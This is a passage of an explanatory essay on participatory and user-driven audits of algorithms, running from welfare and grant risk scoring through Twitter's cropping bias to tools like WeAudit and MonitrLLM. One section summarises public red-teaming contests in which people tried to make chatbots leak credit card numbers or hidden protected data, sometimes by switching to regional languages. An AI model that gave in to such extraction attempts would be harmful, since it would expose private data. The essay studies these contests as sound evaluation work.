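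The settlement data also describe places rather than the people who live in them. Fundación Secretariado Gitano's *FRA survey on the rights of Roma people in the EU published* mentions a study by the foundation which found that 77% of people in substandard settlements were Roma. Nearly a quarter were not, and the audit would miss Roma people who live elsewhere. Publishing the map would let others repeat the work, but it could expose families to eviction or harassment. Eticas says it publishes the data from all its community-led audits, but it should probably withhold the data in this case.

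### Welfare applicants and Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, people on welfare could object to a model before the city used it. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) followed the project for MIT Technology Review in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to investigate more closely for fraud or error. The model weighed 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that shows staff how much each fact adds to a score. When an early version wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, the developers reweighted its training data to reduce the bias.

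The city consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that represents welfare clients and includes some as members. The council objected to the whole project. Its members did not want the city to treat people who asked for help as possible suspects, and they doubted that fraud was a big enough problem to justify the model. They also feared discrimination, reasonably, in a country where the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Better accuracy would have eased only some of these concerns. The council had no power to stop the project, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

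In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on real applications for about three months. The model did not reduce the number of people under investigation, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with something wrong. The bias also returned, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. The developers had corrected the bias they found in old cases, but new applicants differed from the people in those cases. The city ended the project that November because the model had failed its tests.

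The council got the result it wanted from the pilot, but not for the reasons it had given. If Smart Check had passed, the city would still have had to decide whether welfare applicants should get a risk score at all, a question that accuracy tests can't settle. The council was useful because it raised this question early. The city could have settled it before spending years on the model, perhaps by agreeing with welfare clients on what result would be good enough and who would decide.

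### Official data on Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 to 2023 the government's education agency, DUO, used an algorithm to help choose which students to investigate for lying about where they lived. It gave higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those who lived near their parents. It did not use ethnicity or nationality.

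In 2023, journalists reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers were defending against these accusations had a migration background. This was a serious warning, but it did not show how the algorithm had scored everybody else. The nonprofit Algorithm Audit could find out because DUO cooperated and the national statistics office held data on where students and their parents were born. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of more than 250,000 students, which found that students with a non-European migration background had been at a disadvantage compared with students of Dutch origin. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification.

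The Dutch government apologised in 2024 and that November set aside €61 million to repay and compensate more than 10,000 students. None of the three Eticas audits appears to have led to anything comparable. The records probably explain much of the difference, since the Dutch auditors could compare the agency's actual scores with official data on origin, without relying on a proxy for either. Verma, Padh and Thelisson's *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats this as a matter of auditability, a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment. It depends on whether an organisation keeps usable records of its data and decisions and lets auditors see them. DUO also answered to a minister, whom parliament could press to act.

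Students did not lead this audit and could not have produced its main result alone, because even thousands of donated letters from DUO would have described only the students it had accused, not the much larger number it had left alone. Their involvement would have been more valuable earlier, since the algorithm ran for 11 years and students who compared their experiences could have raised the alarm long before journalists did.

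Students could also have questioned the rules directly. An algorithm that treats living close to home as suspicious would flag a student who rents a room from an aunt two streets away, although the arrangement may be honest and more common in some communities than in others. An auditor with only a spreadsheet might not think of this. Students could also have helped decide what compensation should cover, since a refund with interest does not make up for a degree that someone abandoned because they could not pay a fine.

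### Who speaks for a community

In each of the three Eticas audits, an organisation shaped the work more than the people affected did. Irídia's staff interviewed the prisoners. Cedown Jerez recruited people with Down syndrome, who then followed a script. The published account of the Roma audit describes data from Fundación Secretariado Gitano but mentions no role for residents of the settlements. The prisoners and the people with Down syndrome reached the first or second of the four degrees of participation, while the organisations came closer to joint design.

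An organisation's priorities can differ from those of the people it represents. Prisoners might care more about seeing their own file before a parole hearing than about the accuracy of RisCanvi. People with Down syndrome may have had no particular interest in buying life insurance through a webcam. An organisation also has to protect its reputation, funding and relations with government.

Sometimes the partner has a direct stake in the result. Eticas' *Adversarial Audit of ride hailing platforms* (2024) names the Taxi Project 2.0, which aims to improve conditions for taxi workers, and Observatorio TAS as partners in an earlier audit of Uber, Cabify and Bolt. Taxi drivers compete with those platforms. Digital Freedom Fund's *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms* reports that the Taxi Project was preparing a complaint to the Spanish competition authority,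 based on similar price patterns across the apps. The apps affect taxi drivers, so they have every right to commission an audit, but their interests differ from those of passengers in poor neighbourhoods, who might benefit from cheap rides.

A community may also have several organisations that speak for it. Minutes from the Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, Consumo y Agenda 2030 (2025) record that a federation of Roma associations from Andalusia took over a seat in a working group after Fundación Secretariado Gitano resigned from it. An auditor who consulted the federation might have asked different questions.

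Galdon-Clavell and colleagues reply that such organisations supply trust, contacts and knowledge that auditors do not have, and their cases support this. Prisoners have good reason to be wary of a stranger who asks about their risk of reoffending. Fundación Secretariado Gitano handled 399 cases of discrimination and anti-Roma sentiment in 2024, according to its *21st Annual Report on Discrimination and the Roma Community* (2025). Someone who has dealt with hundreds of complaints can recognise a pattern that one family would take for bad luck. Organisations can also take on work and risks that would be unfair to ask of individuals, such as publicly criticising the prison service that controls a prisoner's parole.

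The reply is a convincing reason to work with these groups, but it does not show that they speak for the community. Trust and contacts help an auditor reach people, but those people still need a say in the audit's questions. Amsterdam's council went further by giving welfare clients their own seats, although it had less power over the outcome than an audit partner would. Eticas could do something similar at little cost. Irídia could take the draft findings back to the prisoners it interviewed and publish any objections. Cedown Jerez could ask its members, in plain language, which uses of face analysis worry them before anyone chooses the next system to test.

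## Audits started by users, and contests open to the public

In the Spanish audits, an auditor or an organisation decided which system to examine. Other audits begin when someone using a product for an ordinary purpose notices that it has done something wrong and tells other people, who start testing it too. Shen and colleagues named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and divided it into four phases: users notice a harm, tell others about it, propose and test causes together, and press for a remedy. The phases can overlap or come in a different order, and many audits stop early.

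A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the sentence addressed people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own sentences and found the same error for more countries. A developer's tests would probably not include this combination, but a Persian speaker sending condolences to someone in Lebanon could see the error on the first try.

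Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases of user audits by starting from ones they already knew and searching news sites and social media for more. Such a search misses audits that attracted no attention, so the collection can't show how often user audits succeed.

### The Twitter cropping case

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted on Twitter (now X) that the video-call service Zoom was failing to recognise a Black colleague's face. His screenshot showed the two of them side by side. Twitter used an algorithm to crop wide pictures for previews, and the preview showed only Madland. When he flipped the picture to swap the two faces, the preview still showed only him.

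Thousands of people joined in. One user put the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that the algorithm might prefer McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

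Some of these tests were well designed. Flipping the picture ruled out a simple preference for one side, and swapping the ties ruled out the ties as the cause. But every test of McConnell against Obama used much the same two faces, so together they provide little evidence of how the algorithm treated white and Black people in general.

One user tried to test whether the algorithm generally favoured faces of one race, using 92 comparisons of photographs from a research collection. On a plain white background, the algorithm favoured the Black faces. This was weak evidence, because chance alone can easily move the percentage by ten points with so few comparisons.

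### What the company measured

Twitter first replied at length on 1 October, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company said it had tested the algorithm before release by comparing white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women, 200 times for each pairing, and had found no bias. It admitted that it should have published the method.

Three Twitter employees then ran a larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). The algorithm, trained on records of people's eye movements, gave each point in a picture a score for saliency, meaning how likely people were to look there. It centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. The researchers joined photographs of two celebrities from different groups and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair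 of groups.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that the algorithm favored white people in 54% of comparisons with Black people. Equal treatment would have produced 50% in each type of comparison. The algorithm favored white faces in 57% of comparisons among women and 52% among men. It favored women in 58% of comparisons with men, although some users had complained that it preferred men.

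The earlier test was too small to find gaps of this size reliably. With 200 comparisons, a 54% preference has only about a 20% chance of producing a statistically significant result, and a 58% preference has about a 62% chance, so Twitter could have tested honestly before release and still missed both gaps.

The measured racial gap was also far smaller than it appeared in the threads. Suppose 1,000 people each test a different pair of faces, and the crop favors the white face 54% of the time. That gives 540 people a result favoring the white face and 460 a result favoring the Black face. If everyone in the first group posts their result but only a quarter of the second group does, 82% of the posts will show the crop favoring the white face. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a preview that crops out a Black person seems worth reporting, while the opposite result looks like a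 failed test.

Even a small average preference could exclude someone completely, because the algorithm always chose the face with the higher score, however slight the difference, and everyone who posted that picture got the same crop. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value.

Their margin of error of one percentage point covers only the random choice of pairs from their collection, which included just 213 white women. The racial result depended on the design. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference among photographs of men switched to Black faces. They suspect that light skin stood out against the dark backgrounds of most photographs, which fits both this result and the user's test on a white background. Several users had guessed that contrast was involved.

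Another complaint was that the algorithm cropped pictures to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and found that at most three in each group were cropped around something other than the head, usually something like the number on a sports shirt. This is fair evidence against a general tendency. But the researchers tested photographs of individuals, not groups, so their result does not explain the picture that started the complaint in January 2019, in which the preview cut off the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them.

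Users had shown that Twitter's algorithm sometimes cropped out Black people for no good reason, and the company then showed that this was a pattern and measured its size in one set of photographs. The product change hardly depended on the exact size. Yee and colleagues recommended removing the algorithm, arguing that even a perfectly balanced one would take away people's control over how they appear. In May 2021 Twitter began showing standard-shaped photographs in full on phones, with an accurate preview before posting.

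### The bias bounty

In the summer of 2021, Twitter invited the public to look for harms its researchers had missed. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's AI ethics team, got the idea at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws, and Chowdhury wanted to do the same for bias. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the team had about four weeks to organise the contest. Entrants had from 30 July to 6 August to study the code and submit a bias assessment. Most entries arrived in the final hours, and the team had less than 48 hours to grade them.

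Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize with a program that altered faces to raise their saliency scores. The program made them slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. He needed the code for this, because people posting pictures on Twitter could see which face the algorithm chose but not the scores. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the algorithm also rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes and lighter-skinned emojis over darker ones. None of these findings appeared in the company's own study, which covered only race and gender.

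In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril points out that Twitter got this work cheaply. It paid five winners a total of $7,000, about two weeks' wages for a software engineer, and paid nothing to the roughly 25 other entrants. A member of Twitter's ethics team said finding all these biases would have taken the company a year. Kayser-Bril also objects that Twitter chose a relatively unimportant algorithm. Twitter had already partly retired it, so the findings could do little for Twitter's users, though they may have helped other companies that crop pictures in a similar way.

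### Who does the work in a user audit

In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) studied 17,984 Twitter posts about four cases. The first was Twitter's cropping algorithm. The second was ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors uploaded a photograph of themselves and got a label back. Two artists built it to expose the offensive labels in a well-known set of training images. The third was Portrait AI, a phone app that redrew photographs as old European paintings and often made people of colour look white. The fourth was Apple Card, a credit card that, according to some couples, gave husbands much higher limits than wives.

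The researchers sorted 1,800 posts by hand into five roles and trained a classifier to sort the rest, with an accuracy of 88%.

| | Image cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 |
| Accounts | 10,160 | 2,286 | 1,226 | 1,687 |
| Proposing a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Giving evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
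| Spreading news or inviting others | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Adding social or technical background | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacting, usually with emotion | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Accounts that posted more than once | 5.9% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 12.7% |

Across the four cases, about 24% of posts proposed a cause or gave evidence. In the cropping case the share was 15%, or roughly 1,700 posts. The study does not give the number of people who did more than comment. About 8% of accounts posted more than once, but that figure does not settle the question, because someone could run a careful test and post about it only once.

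The 24% figure could be too high or too low. The study counted pictures from Portrait AI as evidence, even though many people who shared them were only showing off their portraits. But the researchers read only the text of posts, so someone who uploaded a revealing pair of faces with the comment "wow" may have been counted as merely reacting.

Users also seem to have worked things out together only to a limited extent. In the ImageNet Roulette case, the 2,813 posts were spread across 2,233 separate conversations. Even in the cropping case, the typical conversation was a single post, and a few enormous threads contained most of the discussion. Seven of the ten most frequent posters in that case had a research or technical background. Li and colleagues suggest that such people steered the testing, while accounts with many followers drew in other users.

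### Public red-teaming of language models

Public red-teaming gives outsiders a set task, a time limit and a scoring system. The best-known event took place at DEF CON in August 2023, with White House support. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, each contestant had 50 minutes with a randomly assigned language model from one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The 21 challenges included getting a model to reveal a credit card number or make discriminatory statements.

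Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 17,469 conversations and 2,244 contestants, including 220 community college students. The contestants made 2,702 submissions, about one for every six conversations. This ratio is not the models' failure rate, because contestants were trying to make them fail and could start again whenever they got stuck. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots’ weaknesses* summarises the public report, released the following year, which found that the chatbots rarely broke their own rules but readily gave false information. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the result is now of historical interest.

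The organisers changed the task in 2024 so that a single strange answer was no longer enough. Contestants looked for flaws in one model, OLMo, that its model card, the document describing what the model should and should not do, did not mention. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a panel from OLMo's own safety programme decided which reports justified a change to the documents and paid cash bounties for them. This is closer to an audit because it tests a stated claim, although the judges represented the organisation that made the claim. In *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at a Georgetown University policy centre, describes winning the grand prize for the best single submission. An event open to everybody can therefore still favour professionals.

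Singapore's government held a contest on cultural bias in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. According to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) from IMDA, the government agency responsible for digital technology, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries, and 308 people took part online later. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, in English and regional languages. They posed as ordinary users and did not try to trick the models. For example, a question about which South Korean province has the prettiest people could draw out a stereotype.

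The experts had more influence than the Las Vegas contestants. Before the event, they held workshops to choose the main types of bias to test in each country. India's group added caste to the organisers' list, and South Korea's added physical appearance. This was joint design on the scale of four degrees of participation, although the participants were mostly academics who may never have suffered the biases they described.

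Trained annotators accepted about 60% of the answers flagged as biased in both groups: 1,335 of 2,209 from the experts and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online event. These rates measure how often the annotators agreed with the contestants. They can't be used to estimate how often the AI systems give biased answers, because nobody flagged the harmless ones.

Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted answers and English for 31%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the contestants' language skills affected the result. The inference also depends on how many attempts contestants made in each language. If they tried about 2.3 times as many prompts in regional languages as in English, the models failed at the same rate in both.

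IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries attacked simulated apps in seven tasks, each of which hid a piece of protected data. Participants succeeded by extracting the data, so the organisers did not need annotators to decide what counted as harmful. IMDA gives no overall success rate in its initial observations, but it does report that simple prompts often worked and that the same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English but got it immediately in Khmer. One example proves little, especially if the participant tried English first and had learned what to ask for, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* says the challenge report reached the same conclusion about regional languages in general.

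These apps existed only for the contest, so the event did not audit a released system. It was also less like a community audit than the 2024 challenge, because the organisers had decided in advance what there was to find.

### Pile-ons and false alarms

Users can investigate whatever concerns them, as long as they can see the system's results. Anyone could test Twitter's image-cropping algorithm for free, but testing Apple Card meant applying for credit, which could affect the applicant's credit rating.

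Whether users investigate a problem also depends on how widely the first complaint spreads. When a user pointed out in January 2019 that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm had cut off women's heads, hardly anyone joined in, and Twitter kept using the algorithm for another 20 months before users protested over racial bias. Shen and colleagues considered several explanations for the different responses, including the attention that the Black Lives Matter movement had drawn to racism by 2020, but could not settle on one.

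Li and colleagues defend the thousands of people who only expressed anger, because their anger brought in journalists and put pressure on companies. This seems right, but a crowd can put just as much pressure on a company that has done nothing wrong. A pile-on could also do far more damage to a small developer, such as the one person who appears to have made Portrait AI, than to Twitter.

Public attention is a poor guide to whether a complaint is true. From about 2011, small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. The accusation led to hundreds of lawsuits and wide publicity, but the owners never proved it. Hotel guests with about the same level of technical skill noticed that choosing the lowest mark for everything on Booking.com still gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10. They were right but attracted little publicity. The site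 later lowered the minimum to 1.

Complaints that Apple Card discriminated against women may have been a false alarm. David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and other couples reported similar gaps. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination against women, although a journalist argued that its methods fell short of a modern algorithm audit. Li and colleagues count the case as a success because the complaints led an authority to act. By that measure, a user audit can succeed even if its central claim is false. It would be better to judge separately whether users were right to ask for an investigation, as they probably were here, and whether they were right about the cause.

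### What earns points

A contest can avoid some of these problems. The organisers can record every attempt, including those that found nothing, and have trained people check the results. But they also choose the system and most of the questions, though contestants sometimes bring their own. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a man at the 2023 event who wanted to know how students in Oklahoma, his home state, could use chatbots to navigate disputes over the teaching of history. Such a question may earn nothing in the contest, even if it matters a great deal to the person asking it.

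Twitter's bounty gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, told Tech Brew that this would discourage work on problems affecting trans people and other small groups, who can suffer some of the worst harms. The judges seem to have found their own rules too limiting, because they improvised "honorable mentions" for important findings that had scored too low to win.

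Rules that reward quantity distort the results in another way. Imagine a contest that gives one point for each biased answer. One contestant discovers that a chatbot guesses people's caste from their surnames, repeats the question with 30 surnames and gets 30 points. Another spends the afternoon confirming a single, more harmful failure and gets one point. The organisers then report that 97% of the failures concerned caste, but that figure reflects the first contestant's method more than the chatbot's behaviour.

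IMDA tried to prevent this in 2024 by rewarding variety and coverage of different biases as well as the number of prompts. But it also designed the scoring to encourage failures that took only one prompt, because these are easier to turn into automated tests. It then cited the 86% of accepted answers that had needed only one prompt as evidence that bias was easy to find. Some of that 86% must come from the scoring. A better test would give every contestant the same number of attempts and report the share of all first prompts that produced a biased answer.

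## Workshops and tools for auditors without technical training

The users who complained about Twitter's cropping algorithm could see that something was wrong, but most of their posts contained little that engineers could use. Researchers have since built tools and run workshops to help people without training in auditing turn such suspicions into usable evidence. Some projects examined products already in public use. Others used prototypes or written scenarios, which can show how well people audit but not how any released system behaves.

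### How WeAudit works

WeAudit is a website for testing text-to-image models, which generate pictures from a written description called a prompt. Before building it, Deng, Wang and colleagues (*WeAudit*, 2025) watched 11 people look for bias in Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model. All 11 had trouble explaining what was wrong with a picture. One compared pictures for the prompts "rich people" and "poor people" and noticed that the poor people all dressed alike, but could not say why that was a problem.

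The website supports six activities: exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. Users explore and inspect by entering two prompts and viewing the pictures side by side. Comparison helps because a biased set of pictures can look normal on its own. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were much better quality. Users who don't know where to start can open any of 50 examples from earlier audits by experts. They can also see which groups and harms other users have reported most and least.

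Each example ends by asking the user to think of prompts that might cause similar harm to them or people they care about. The report form then asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like without the problem. The last answer often clarifies what the user objected to, even if engineers don't adopt the suggested fix. The user can also tick a box to say the report concerns their own identity.

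Each report appears on a forum, where other people can add evidence or disagree. To verify a report, other people answer a short survey about whether it is clear and whether they understand why its writer finds the pictures harmful. A comment or survey answer may prompt the writer to go back and test something new.

### The WeAudit study

Deng and colleagues tested the website with 45 students at a US university. The study lasted three weeks, but the organised testing took place in one 40-minute session, after which the students could continue on the forum. The students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared two prompts, and 17 students posted 62 comments. In a survey, 31 of the 45 said the structure of the report form had helped them express or understand the harm.

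Ten practitioners, most of them at large US companies, then reviewed the website and the reports. All ten thought the reports helped them understand what users objected to, and several wanted the side-by-side comparison for their internal tests. They also liked comments that expressed surprise, because these suggested which failures to fix first. One explained that surprising pictures were the ones likely to cause trouble if somebody posted them on Twitter. The reports were about another organisation's model, so the practitioners' approval does not show that a company would act on reports about its own model.

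Deng and colleagues paid 84 crowd workers to verify the reports. On average, about 80% of the workers said they understood why the writer found the pictures harmful. This shows that most reports made sense, but not that the model would produce the same bias again.

Repeating the test matters because each set of pictures is small. One student's comment mentions six pictures for a prompt. If the model draws a woman half the time for each of two prompts, the numbers of women in two sets of six will still differ by three or more about 15% of the time. A user who tries five such pairs has about a 55% chance of seeing at least one gap that large. The students tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, so some of their reports may describe chance differences. An engineer could check by generating a few hundred more pictures from the same prompts.

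Verification by majority vote can also discard reports from small groups, which are the reports a community audit most needs to keep. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm a student had reported, but most of the crowd workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these students came from groups with few members among the workers.

The examples influenced what students found. Students who opened more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, but some of those reports closely copied the examples. One student looked at an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots. Race and gender accounted for 69% of the labels for affected groups, even though the website pointed out neglected topics.

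No comparison group tested the model without WeAudit, so the study can't show how many of these harms the students would have found anyway. Deng and colleagues chose students because they did not want to burden marginalised communities with an early-stage tool. This was considerate, but it means the study doesn't show how well the tool would work for people with less education or computer experience.

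### IndieLabel and predicted judgements

An earlier tool, IndieLabel, was designed for audits too large for one person to do by hand. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how Michelle Lam, a graduate student at Stanford, and her colleagues used it to audit Perspective API, a program that flagged abusive comments for publishers such as The New York Times.

The auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the boundary between toxic and acceptable. IndieLabel then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts how the auditor would rate a much larger collection. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) identifies the technique as collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's ratings from those of people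 who have given similar ratings. The auditor then chooses a topic, and a chart shows where Perspective's ratings differ from the auditor's predicted ones. The auditor reads the comments behind the chart and selects some to report, with notes.

Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits, along with some new ones. For example, Perspective flagged too many comments about race or sexual assault, and too many uses of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The auditors also disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was used as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. Lam wants developers to see such disagreements and choose deliberately between the views.

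A chart based on predicted ratings can exaggerate a problem. Suppose IndieLabel correctly predicts whether a person would call a comment toxic 80% of the time, and Perspective's rating actually differs from that person's on about 10% of comments. If IndieLabel's errors are unrelated to these differences, the chart will show disagreement on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of comments, and fewer than a third of those disagreements will be real. The auditor can remove the false ones by reading the comments, but the 26% is too inflated to quote as a finding.

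### MonitrLLM and everyday conversations

People use WeAudit and IndieLabel specifically to look for faults, whereas MonitrLLM collects evidence from conversations that people have with ChatGPT for their own purposes. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcript does not show what the person was trying to do or whether they succeeded, so the browser extension adds a short form. The user describes the conversation, its purpose and how it went, rates it from 1 to 5, and pastes in a link. The program fetches the transcript and stores it with the answers. Users can delete their submissions at any time.

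In a two-week trial, researchers suggested that each of 26 students submit one report a day. The students submitted 206 reports, a little over half the suggested number. The average rating in the 194 usable reports was 4.19 out of 5, yet the students' notes and ratings showed that about 23% of the conversations had failed to meet their goals. One student's rating of 4 would suggest a success on its own, but the student had asked 16 follow-up questions and noted that about 10% of what ChatGPT had told them was inaccurate.

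Conversations with at least one follow-up question failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single-question conversations. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty, although a company might interpret it as a sign of interest. But most of the longer conversations succeeded, so length alone does not reliably indicate failure. Students also reported more failures in academic work (30%) than in personal use (22%), but with only 100 academic conversations and 60 personal ones, a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

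The 23% is not ChatGPT's general failure rate, because the students chose which conversations to submit, and it leaves out errors they did not notice. In the benefits chatbot example, a claimant who is wrongly told that a job will end her mobility allowance might give the chatbot 5 out of 5 for a clear answer. An audit of such a chatbot would still need a welfare adviser to check the answers, including those in conversations users rated highly.

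MonitrLLM's designers describe it as community-centred but acknowledge that they wrote the questions and the categories of failure themselves. The software is open source, so another group can change the questions. That group would also have to decide who owns the records and who may see them, which the trial did not settle.

### Teachers in Hawai'i design their own tools

Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, asked a community what it wanted in a tool before anyone built one. In March 2025, 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on O'ahu each attended one of four one-hour workshops. Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. Most of the teachers had used AI in their teaching. In the workshops, they looked at material from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths problem about picking pineapples and a conversation with a simulated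 Captain James Cook. They then sketched tools that would help them catch problems in such material.

The teachers raised five concerns about how AI represents Hawai'i. It made factual mistakes, such as mixing up two traditional stories about the hero Maui. It gave a shallow picture of the islands, told their history from a Western point of view, overlooked the diversity of their people and presented Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past.

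The teachers proposed three tools, which would trace an answer's sources, show which viewpoints it included or left out, and flag problems. Similar features exist elsewhere, but these teachers wanted something more specific. Traditional stories and proverbs have several legitimate interpretations, so checking a source against a single correct version would not work. Teachers in one workshop wanted to know who had taught the source's author, because they judge whether to trust an interpretation partly by the line of teachers behind it. A designer who knew only ordinary fact-checking would probably have provided only a link to the source.

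The teachers did not all recognise the same harms. Many found the pineapple problem offensive because of the role that plantations played in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some saw no bias in it. Some had never heard of the traditional bamboo stamp that an AI tool had drawn wrongly. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that less experienced teachers flag doubtful answers for others with more cultural knowledge to review. They argue that a community should share the work of auditing rather than leave it to each person alone. Teachers in different workshops disagreed about who should oversee it. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

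These tools exist only as designs, and tracing a chatbot's answer to its sources is still technically difficult. Half the teachers said they had encountered bias when using AI for their own work. These reports are better evidence about the products than the teachers' reactions to examples the researchers selected, but they do not show how often bias occurs.

### Two programs that predict people's needs

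Patients and children assessed by software may never see the results. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops on two such programs with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents who had no expertise in AI. NHS Scotland uses one, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other, SAM, is a prototype that analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

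The participants had to identify each program's possible effects, decide how to measure them and suggest features for audit tools. They easily identified effects, including some missing from existing lists of AI harms. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), they insisted on recording benefits as well as harms. They also wanted a third verdict for effects that fit neither "pass" nor "fail".

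Measurement was much harder for them. Suppose a patient representative suspects that a program like SPARRA underestimates the risk for people who rarely visit a doctor. An auditor could test this by taking everyone who went into hospital last year and comparing how often the program had given a low score to people who rarely saw a doctor and to those who went often. Someone can have a well-founded suspicion without knowing how to turn it into a comparison like this. The participants did better with step-by-step prompts and examples of measures from earlier work, which suggests that a community group should have a statistician to call on.

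Although SPARRA is in use, the workshops used it as an example for designing better audits. They produced possible effects and ideas for tools, but these are not evidence of how accurately SPARRA scores patients.

### A planted fault in a search engine

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) examines what untrained auditors miss. The researchers built a search engine for a copy of Wikipedia so they could plant a fault in the engine. In late 2025, 21 people each attended one of three two-and-a-half-hour workshops.

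The participants first searched for "famous doctor" with a keyword-matching program, which gave poor results. They then tried a neural network that accounted for meaning, and it found biographies of doctors. The network got a perfect score on a standard measure of ranking quality, but participants noticed that most of the doctors were European men, which the measure could not detect because it covered only relevance.

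For the third task, the researchers added filters and more information about each page. These additions helped participants see bias, but they also wanted ways to report or correct it. One participant compared the filters to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Across the workshops, participants described effects on what people believe, who appears in the results, who controls the search system, and society more widely.

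The last search was for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The researchers had inserted words into one person's biography to push it from 17th place into the top five. Participants accepted the result at first and became suspicious only after the facilitators asked them several times to look more closely. Rezk and colleagues conclude that the neural network's earlier success had made people less critical.

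This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it properly. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and nobody saw the planted result in the keyword version. The biography also mentioned brands that its subject had advertised, so it did not look absurd in a search for one of those brands. A better test would show the planted result to half the participants before they had any reason to trust the network.

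Many of the participants were students, and the researchers chose every search term, so the participants may have missed faults that people would notice when searching for subjects they know well. The method of planting faults is worth copying because it shows organisers how well participants can find them. If participants find only four of ten planted faults, their failure to find any in another audit is weak evidence that the system has none.

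### Four imagined systems at Queer in AI

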